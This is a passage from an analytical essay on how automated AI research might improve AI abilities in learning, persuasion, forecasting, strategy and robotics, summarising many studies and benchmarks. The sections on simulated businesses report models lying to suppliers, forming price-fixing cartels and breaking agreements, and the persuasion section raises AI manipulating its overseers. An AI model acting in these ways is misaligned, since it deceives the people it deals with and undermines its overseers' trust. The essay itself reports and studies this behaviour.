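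Reed objects that automated researchers would have nothing suitable to test the algorithms on, since they could hardly tell which of two methods of continual learning was better without a varied set of real problems. But a laboratory could create some of that variety by withholding fields it already has data for. It could leave everything about law out of a model's training, for instance, and then measure how quickly the model learned law under each method. The learning rules that Oh and colleagues discovered on games improved as they added more games, which supports Reed's view that variety matters, though that variety came from simulation. A method chosen by withholding fields would probably work best in fields similar to those, and could still disappoint where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

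Patel also notes that companies teach models to make PowerPoint slides, which automating AI research does not require. He infers that the companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly, and Reed repeats the inference. The training is not strong evidence of this, because a company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still want revenue from office software in the meantime. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, instead of again for every customer.

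If someone discovered a human-like learning method, the effect could be sudden. One critic of an earlier essay by Patel estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If an algorithm could learn as much as a person does from the same data and computation, companies would already have enough chips to train systems far beyond any person. But the critic thought AI would probably automate AI R&D first, while still learning less efficiently than the best people, by practising in huge numbers of environments and copying whatever one system learned to all the others.

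Patel expects the main gains after that point to come from what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of a model would do different jobs, and the developer would combine what they learned into a single model. His later essay describes a technique that might make this possible, called on-policy self-distillation. By the end of a long session, a copy of the model has built up useful experience in its working memory. The developer trains the original model to make the same predictions as that copy. The method doesn't require anyone to write an automatic score, so it could work in fields where success is hard to check, provided that the copy learned the right lessons during the session.

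His forecasts are more cautious than the phrase suggests. In December 2025 he thought companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He also expected competitors to copy each advance quickly. In the later essay, he imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and, if it gets a thumbs up, pass on what it learned.

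Patel and Reed both think AI systems will have to work in the economy to gain most of their abilities, but they disagree about how slow this must be. Reed describes it as laborious and expensive. Patel thinks companies would adopt a truly human-like AI very quickly, since firms already absorb skilled immigrants without much delay and an AI could read a firm's internal documents in minutes. If he is right, the shortage of data would hold back AI in office work for perhaps months after such a system existed. The delay could be much longer in fields where the results of each decision take years to appear.

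### Experiments that have to wait for one another

The need to run experiments one after another, the other point of dispute at the CSET workshop, would slow even a perfect learner, because it would still have to wait for each result. Simulation can remove some of the waiting, as can "self-driving" laboratories, which automate real experiments and have begun to appear in fields such as materials science. It is unclear how far either will work in other fields, and Toner and colleagues suggest tracking both as AI R&D becomes more automated.

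*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives a way to estimate how much the remaining slow tasks would matter. It models research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. A parameter θ describes how well success at one task makes up for weakness at another. With θ = 1, progress depends on the ordinary average of the tasks, so high enough output on one can make up for low output on the rest. With θ = −1, it depends on the harmonic mean, which is determined mostly by the weakest tasks. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, so both averages are 1. If the output of one task becomes infinite, the ordinary average also becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

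Suppose that a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and materials and two thirds on staff, that θ is −1, and that AI makes all of the machine tasks infinitely productive. These tasks accounted for a third of what was holding back research, so progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it no longer needs for machines to its staff, which buys 1.5 times as much of their work. The total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In general, if x is the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI still can't do, then

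maximum speed-up = 1 / x²

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | x | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of the machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Those and 25% of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Those and 50% of the human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| Those and 90% of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

Under these assumptions, the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. Jones finds that AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up became possible, and even then it would need almost unlimited ability. If it took over 80% of them, it would need only about ten times the productivity of today's machines. He expects AI to have an enormous effect in pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, and perhaps a modest one in drug development and particle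 physics, which depend more on experiments.

A value of −1 for θ is plausible but uncertain. It is the typical estimate from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study measured how researchers' contributions combine, not what happens when machines improve. Jones also observes that his computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

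These figures may be too optimistic for a field that depends on serial experiments. The model assumes that a laboratory can use the money it saves to buy more of the work that AI can't do. Extra money helps little if the remaining work is waiting two years to see whether patients are still healthy. The laboratory would then get only one of the two gains. If the shares in the table described time instead of spending, automating 90% of the human tasks would speed up research 15-fold instead of 225-fold.

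But Jones's model may also be too pessimistic, since its list of tasks is fixed. A better researcher might need fewer experiments to reach the same answer, or find a design that avoids the slowest ones. The speed-ups are only initial, and research could later slow down as the easier discoveries run out, or speed up if new discoveries made others possible.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a small randomised trial that directly tested whether AI advice overcomes the practical difficulty of laboratory work. Of the 153 novices in the trial, some had access to AI models and the rest did not. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, against 6.6% of the group without it. If the groups were of about equal size, that is four people against five.

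The result is consistent with the view that written knowledge is not the main obstacle for beginners, who also need hands-on practice. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured how well people worked with AI advice, and automated laboratories might need much less human skill. The models dated from mid-2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. At the current pace of AI development, the leading companies will usually have replaced the models tested by the time a trial this long publishes its results.

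## Persuasion

Researchers can fairly easily measure how persuasive a short conversation about politics is by asking people for their opinion before and after it. Several groups have done this with thousands of participants. Their experiments indicate which changes make an AI system more persuasive, and therefore how much persuasion might improve even if automated researchers never worked on it.

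### Where persuasive power comes from

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant had a typed conversation, averaging nine minutes, with a model that argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

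The table shows how many points each change to the AI system added on the 100-point scale. The last column gives the baseline effect from the version of the article that Hackenburg and colleagues prepared for *Science*.

| Change | Added effect | Baseline effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much pre-training computation | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
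| Choosing replies with a reward model (companies' finished models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The estimate for computation comes from 17 models that differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000. Among models that the researchers gave identical conversational training, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computation. Among models that companies trained in their own ways, it was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, about as much as the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase.

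Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than scale. The GPT-4o comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that the post-training has to be aimed at persuasion. OpenAI has not explained what it changed between the two versions, and the gain may have been a side effect of making the model more useful or more talkative.

The reward model was a direct attempt to improve persuasion. It learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Companies' finished models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for picking the best one to help much. Training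 models to imitate 9,270 persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Neither method had models practise persuasion by trial and error, as they practise coding in reinforcement learning, so the study may understate what a determined developer could achieve.

The researchers also tried eight prompts, and the one asking for facts and evidence worked best. Prompts based on moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first) did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the participant helped little, even when a model had the participant's age, party, ideology and reasons for holding an opinion.

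The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. With the facts prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. But the inaccuracy may be only a by-product of making more claims, since telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

### A partial failure to replicate

Prompting models to use facts has not made them consistently more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, and found no overall advantage for the facts prompt. In the second experiment, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people supporting a policy from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Citing sources and numbers was not associated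 with larger changes of opinion, but urging people to take a concrete action was. These associations could have other causes, since a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who already seem to agree.

Chen and colleagues also give general ability more credit for persuasiveness than Hackenburg and colleagues do. In an earlier study, Chen's group found Claude 3.5 about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but the newer models clearly did better. On immigration, for example, they raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The researchers attribute the improvement to recent gains in general capability.

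The researchers' own results make this hard to establish. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. Companies had also changed how they trained their models in the meantime. Still, every new model beat the advertisement without any training by the researchers, so some persuasive ability evidently comes with ordinary model development.

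### Debaters and canvassers

The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and Oxford University. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that has since been revised, reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI, and the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

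The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The AI systems used the facts prompt. Their human rivals ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
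| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

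The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, with replies of about 50 words that took a minute and a half to arrive. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from the volume of material it could produce, and there is little evidence from the experiment that it understood people better than the debaters did.

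Some of that advantage came from the platform's rules, which disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better. The restrictions on the AI changed its speed and message length together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was therefore slightly more than three times the canvassers', up from nearly three times in the first version of the preprint. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation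 achieves, which earlier research had found effective at getting people to act. The canvassers worked through a chat window, so the result may not apply to fundraising in person.

### Opinions, lasting change and action

An immediate change of opinion is the easiest result to measure, but a campaign needs the change to last until election day. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in a related experiment on elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland. In the United States, they moved Trump supporters by almost 4 points, and about a third of the effect remained after a month.

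Persuasive effects shrink considerably over longer periods. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments again in September 2026, and 2,782 answered the opinion questions, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

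Getting people to act may also require different methods from changing their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots encourage 14,779 people to support real petitions and the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, the chatbots increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The facts prompt was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques increased it by 23.7 points.

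The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on petition signing was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. The experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, because they had only 15 and 8 conditions, which differed little in signing. But a weak relationship is plausible, because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. An automated researcher that trained a chatbot to change opinions could therefore keep raising the chatbot's score without making it much better at mobilising supporters.

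In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the GovAI economist Tadepalli doubts that any of these results carry over outside experiments. He points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models, yet he finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working in practice. He thinks this matters for other abilities too, because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-judge skills for which test scores can be compared with real results. His argument has force, though a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect from outside. The rapid fading of the effects partly explains the gap between experiments and practice, as does the difficulty of getting people to discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes without paying them.

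The experiments also cover only part of what people fear. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The experiments blur this line somewhat, because participants were poor at noticing false claims. But no experiment tested threats, impersonation or a friendship built over months, tactics an AI might use to influence its overseers.

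### What automated researchers could add

If automated AI research made software 1,000 times as efficient, and this helped persuasion as much as 1,000 times the pre-training computation would, the trend in the *Science* study predicts a gain of about 4.8 points. This would be a large effect in politics, but it is small next to what the same improvement might do for coding. Results from recent models don't suggest a faster trend. The AI systems that faced the debaters moved opinions by about 13 to 14 points, while the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training in the *Science* study had already reached 15.9. The comparison is rough because the questions and control groups differed and the newer experiments still included ChatGPT-4o.

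Redirected research can achieve more because persuasion data are cheap. The 56,283 conversations behind the reward model took roughly 8,400 hours of participants' time. At the debater study's rate of £12 an hour, that would cost about £100,000, excluding time spent on questionnaires. A company that runs a popular chatbot could collect far more data from its own users, for example by recording which recommendations lead to a purchase.

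Testing improvements would be harder than collecting examples. About 1,000 conversations with the elite debaters were enough to measure the AI's lead only to within 1.5 points either way. A developer who tried 100 training methods with 1,000 conversations each would need 100,000 conversations, more than in the entire *Science* study, and could still miss an improvement of one point. A reward model can screen ideas cheaply by simulating an audience, but it would need regular checks against real people. Training for opinion changes that last ten months would be slower still, since each round of scores would take that long to arrive.

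Persuasion may also have a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that people can be persuaded only so far, and reading speed limits how many claims an AI can usefully make. In the debater study, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. To triple them again at the same length per claim, the AI would have to send around 5,000 words in a 14-minute conversation, faster than most people can read. Further gains would have to come from choosing better arguments, repeated conversations or relationships of trust, and these experiments provide little evidence about any of them.

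Better AI research would also make each conversation cheaper, although it would not supply people willing to listen. For someone who already has an audience, such as the operator of a popular app, persuasion research could be a modest extra project. The UK AI Security Institute does not release most of its transcripts, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models. This keeps a free dataset from small groups, but a well-funded group could probably buy its own.

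## Strategy, forecasting and running organisations

Strategic ability is skill at making good decisions over long periods, with incomplete information, while other agents pursue their own aims. Generals need it to plan campaigns, and companies need it to decide whether to enter new markets.

Strategy is harder to train than persuasion, where an experiment can produce a score within minutes. A company that enters a market this year might not know for five years whether the decision was good. It can't go back and try again, and by the time it faces a similar choice, its rivals and customers will have changed. People may also disagree about the result. If the company lost money for five years but drove out its main competitor, its managers might call the plan a success while its shareholders called it a failure. Reinforcement learning therefore has little usable feedback to learn from.

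Some parts of strategy are easier to measure. Researchers can check predictions against events, count the money an AI makes in a simulated business, and record who wins a game.

### Forecasting against experts

Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting platform, projected in February 2026 that AI systems could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It asks both groups the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and compares the best bots' combined forecast with the professionals'. The table's first four results come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a research synthesis, and the last comes from Metaculus's analysis of its spring tournament. A score of zero would mean equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

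| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals over the first four tournaments, although the language models behind them were improving, and then the gap almost closed. The last two comparisons used only 93 and 99 questions, so chance could have hidden a more gradual improvement. Even in spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot.

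AI forecasters did even better over the summer. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company that built the AI in question, reports that an AI had already come third in the spring edition of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won for the first time in the summer edition, with other AIs second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

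Most of these bots are general language models inside a harness that searches the news, runs several models and combines their answers. Their developers did not train them on data about the questions. The choice of model mattered most in the early tournaments, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, which estimates that a good harness improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The winner of the summer cup, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

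Specialised training has produced smaller gains. The startup Mantic used reinforcement learning to raise an open OpenAI model's score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Gemini 3 Pro, a general model. Progress in general models therefore seems to carry over to forecasting with little extra work. But nobody has shown that practice at AI research caused the improvement in forecasting.

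### Disputes about the scores

The superforecasters' predictions on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with current AI systems, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline is a frozen snapshot. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

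Another problem is that a forecaster can score well by copying other forecasts. Tests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a betting market gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the market scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and so does a bot that copies the market's 70%.

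On the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters' median, beat the price after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports that two years of larger models added almost nothing to the information already in the price. Superforecasters added about ten times as much, but only one round of their forecasts was available.

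Some developers claim to beat markets. Hindustan Times reports that one of the people behind Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Many people bet on Kalshi, so the most successful few would look impressive even if luck played a large part.

### From predicting to choosing

A strategist needs to know what will happen if she acts, which is harder than predicting what will happen anyway. Suppose forecasters expect a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. Voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already failing, so we can't tell from the forecast whether their victory would harm the economy.

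Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

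AI systems' long-term forecasts remain almost untested. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system put the chance at 7% and gave sensible reasons, but nobody can score the answer for years.

Developers can avoid some of the wait for real outcomes by training on past events, but they need events that happened after the model's training data ended. They can give a bot a snapshot of old news, have it predict what came next, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. If the events are older, the underlying language model may have read about the outcome during pre-training, and telling it to pretend otherwise doesn't work well. This restriction leaves little room for plans that take years.

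### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can run a business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the model's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

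GPT-6 Astra leads the table with $15,515 (± 1,074), followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± 2,094). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, made $8,018 (± 1,367). The best score has risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives each model written instructions and tools for notes and reminders but doesn't train it. The gains therefore come from the developers' training, which may have included similar practice businesses.

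Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor, but fixed prices less often and showed none of the older model's deceptive behaviour. Part of the older model's profit may have come from a willingness to lie to suppliers, which a developer can change without making the model any better or worse at planning.

Reed says Claude writes good advice about the board game Dominion but plays it poorly, and the vending test showed a similar gap. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes GPT-5.1 paying $2.40 each for cans of soda and sending money to a supplier that had gone out of business. The model could presumably have explained why both were mistakes. The best models now find cheaper suppliers or keep negotiating, so the gap between advice and action can narrow without anyone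 training a model on real companies' decisions.

However, the vending machine simulation has fixed rules and a single number to maximise, so success in it does little to answer Reed's doubt that being able to predict every word of a politician's biography would help an AI become president. Reed gives no win rates for Claude at Dominion, so it is hard to say how much newer models have improved at the game.

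### Competing with other agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

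A small example shows why breaking a price agreement is tempting. If three machines share 300 customers equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of 100 × $0.65 = $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and every customer chooses the cheapest machine, it makes 300 × $0.64 = $192. But the game lasts a year, and rivals who lose their customers can cut their own prices and refuse the next deal, so a good strategist would have to weigh the immediate profit against the loss of trust.

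Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies. No one had told the models to fix prices, but doing so was one way to pursue the goal they were given.

A model's performance alone may be a poor guide to its performance against others. GPT-5.5 made $7,524 in the single-player test, well below Claude Opus 4.7's $10,937, but beat it in the Arena without lying to suppliers. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites Sam Altman as the source for this. He runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

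The board game Diplomacy is a harder test of negotiation. Seven players bargain in private, then move at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta trained it on tens of thousands of human games and combined its language model with a separate planning system. Cicero's skill came from work specific to Diplomacy, while the vending scores rose with general progress.

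Meta's researchers had also trained a program to play a version of Diplomacy without messages, using only games against itself. Its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games. In a game with several players, a good move often depends on customs that the others share, while a strong chess move is strong whatever the opponent expects. So self-play might prepare an AI less well for Reed's games of Twilight Imperium than it prepared AlphaZero for chess, and real politics has far more customs to learn.

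### Real shops

Agents running real shops have done worse than the simulations might suggest. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Claude ran a small shop inside Anthropic's offices, choosing the products, setting prices and talking to customers. According to Toner, it turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

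In a sequel that December at the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as its chief executive. The kiosk's orders included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Reporters manipulated the business into giving away its stock, and it ended in financial ruin. Adding an AI manager didn't protect it from this manipulation.

Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it failed to schedule anyone for opening day but persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate article from September that found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast.

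The shop is weak evidence about current models. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among the leaders in the simulation, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Rent alone is $90,000 a year, which is a lot to cover by selling books and candles. Andon Labs' founders didn't expect the shop to make much money.

### Whether managing research is strategic work

A company that fully automated AI R&D would need AI to do the work of research directors as well as programmers. A director divides limited computing power between teams, decides when to abandon a disappointing project, guesses what competitors will release, and commits months of work to a plan before knowing whether it is good. If this is strategic work, a system that can do all AI R&D must already have some strategic ability, and practice at research management would improve it. This is a more specific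 version of the argument from agency in AI 2027.

The amount of strategy AI research requires depends partly on how much computing power each experiment uses. If a laboratory has ten promising ideas and testing each one takes 1% of its computing power, it can test them all and keep the best, with little need for judgement. If each test takes 30%, it can test only three and has to choose well. When experiments use little computing power, an automated laboratory can replace strategy with trial and error. A political party can't do the same, because it can't run ten campaigns for one election and keep the best.

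Management practice could also be easy to arrange. A company could give an AI manager a thousand small research projects, each with a fixed budget, a team of agents and a test score at the end. The AI would learn to delegate, drop failing work and watch its agents for reward hacking. These skills would help it run other organisations. But the AI would learn little from these projects about rivals who form alliances, or about people who disagree over what counts as success.

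The largest decisions in AI research can't be scored quickly either. If a company does two major training runs a year, it learns only twice a year whether it chose well, and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. The prediction a research director most needs is how fast AI will improve, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

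AI could therefore do most AI R&D with little loss of speed while people still make the few large decisions. In that case, the loop would run without needing or producing much strategic ability. If AI makes those decisions too, it would have to learn from a few slow results, as a politician does, or from small projects that may not resemble the large ones.

To test whether research management trains strategy, researchers could train one copy of a model to manage small research projects and another on ordinary coding tasks, then have both play Freeciv and the Vending-Bench Arena against the same opponents. A clear lead for the first copy in both games would be good evidence that research management skills transfer to strategy, though both games have fixed rules and a final score.

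## Why robots lack training data and how the gap is being filled

A robot's work is usually easier to judge than a strategist's, since anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but robots lack training examples. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, while hardly anyone had a reason to record how a hand moves, instant by instant, as it folds a shirt. Automated researchers working on robotics would have to find or make such recordings.

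### How a robot learns to move

The program that controls a learning robot is called a policy. It takes in camera images, joint angles and usually a written instruction, and produces the next movements. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe two main ways to train one. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce what a person did in each recorded situation. Small errors can build up, because if the gripper drifts to a position no recording covers, the policy may not have learned how to recover. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the results of its own attempts. This is slower on real hardware than in software because a person or a sensor has to judge each attempt, and someone may have to put the objects back before the next one.

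Developers rarely train robot models from scratch. A vision-language-action model begins as a model that processes images and text, then learns to output movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T are examples. World-action models usually begin as video generators, then learn to predict the next moments of video together with the robot's movements. Progress in general AI therefore improves robots partly by providing better starting models.

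Robot training data consists of recordings of individual attempts at a task, often lasting a few minutes or less. Each recording contains video, the robot's position and movements at each instant, and a text label. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the movement of two arms with 16 numbers per frame. Each hand has three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. At 30 frames a second, an hour of recording produces about 1.7 million numbers. The internet has almost no data of this kind. A cooking video shows a hand cracking an egg, but it doesn't record the hand's exact position in three dimensions or how hard it pressed.

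### The 100,000-year estimate

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), a *Science Robotics* editorial by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley.

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest reported dataset from people steering robots holds about one year of data, which many people and robots collected together in under a year.
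3. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take about 100,000 years.

The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up, that no other kind of data counts, and that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs hours of text. The last assumption is the hardest to assess because nobody knows how to convert between the two. An hour of reading covers perhaps 15,000 words, while an hour of robot data holds over a million numbers, most of them nearly identical to the ones just before. Goldberg used the result to argue for other sources of data, and he expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually.

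Collection has sped up a great deal since then. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person human video, or about 114 years of footage. The largest dataset would pass 100,000 years of footage in about three years if it kept growing tenfold annually, but it would take nearly nine centuries if it grew by 114 years of footage annually. Dyna's video contains no robot movements, so whether it helps close Goldberg's gap depends on how well robots can learn from human video.

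### Steering robots and recording hands

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while the system records what every motor does. This produces exactly the data a policy needs, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a robot model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, calls the method slow, costly and tied to particular hardware, and says the recordings tend to be repetitive. Collections remain small. For example, LingBot-VA, a comparison model in *HumanScale* (2026), learned from 20,000 hours of robot data, or a little over two years of continuous recording.

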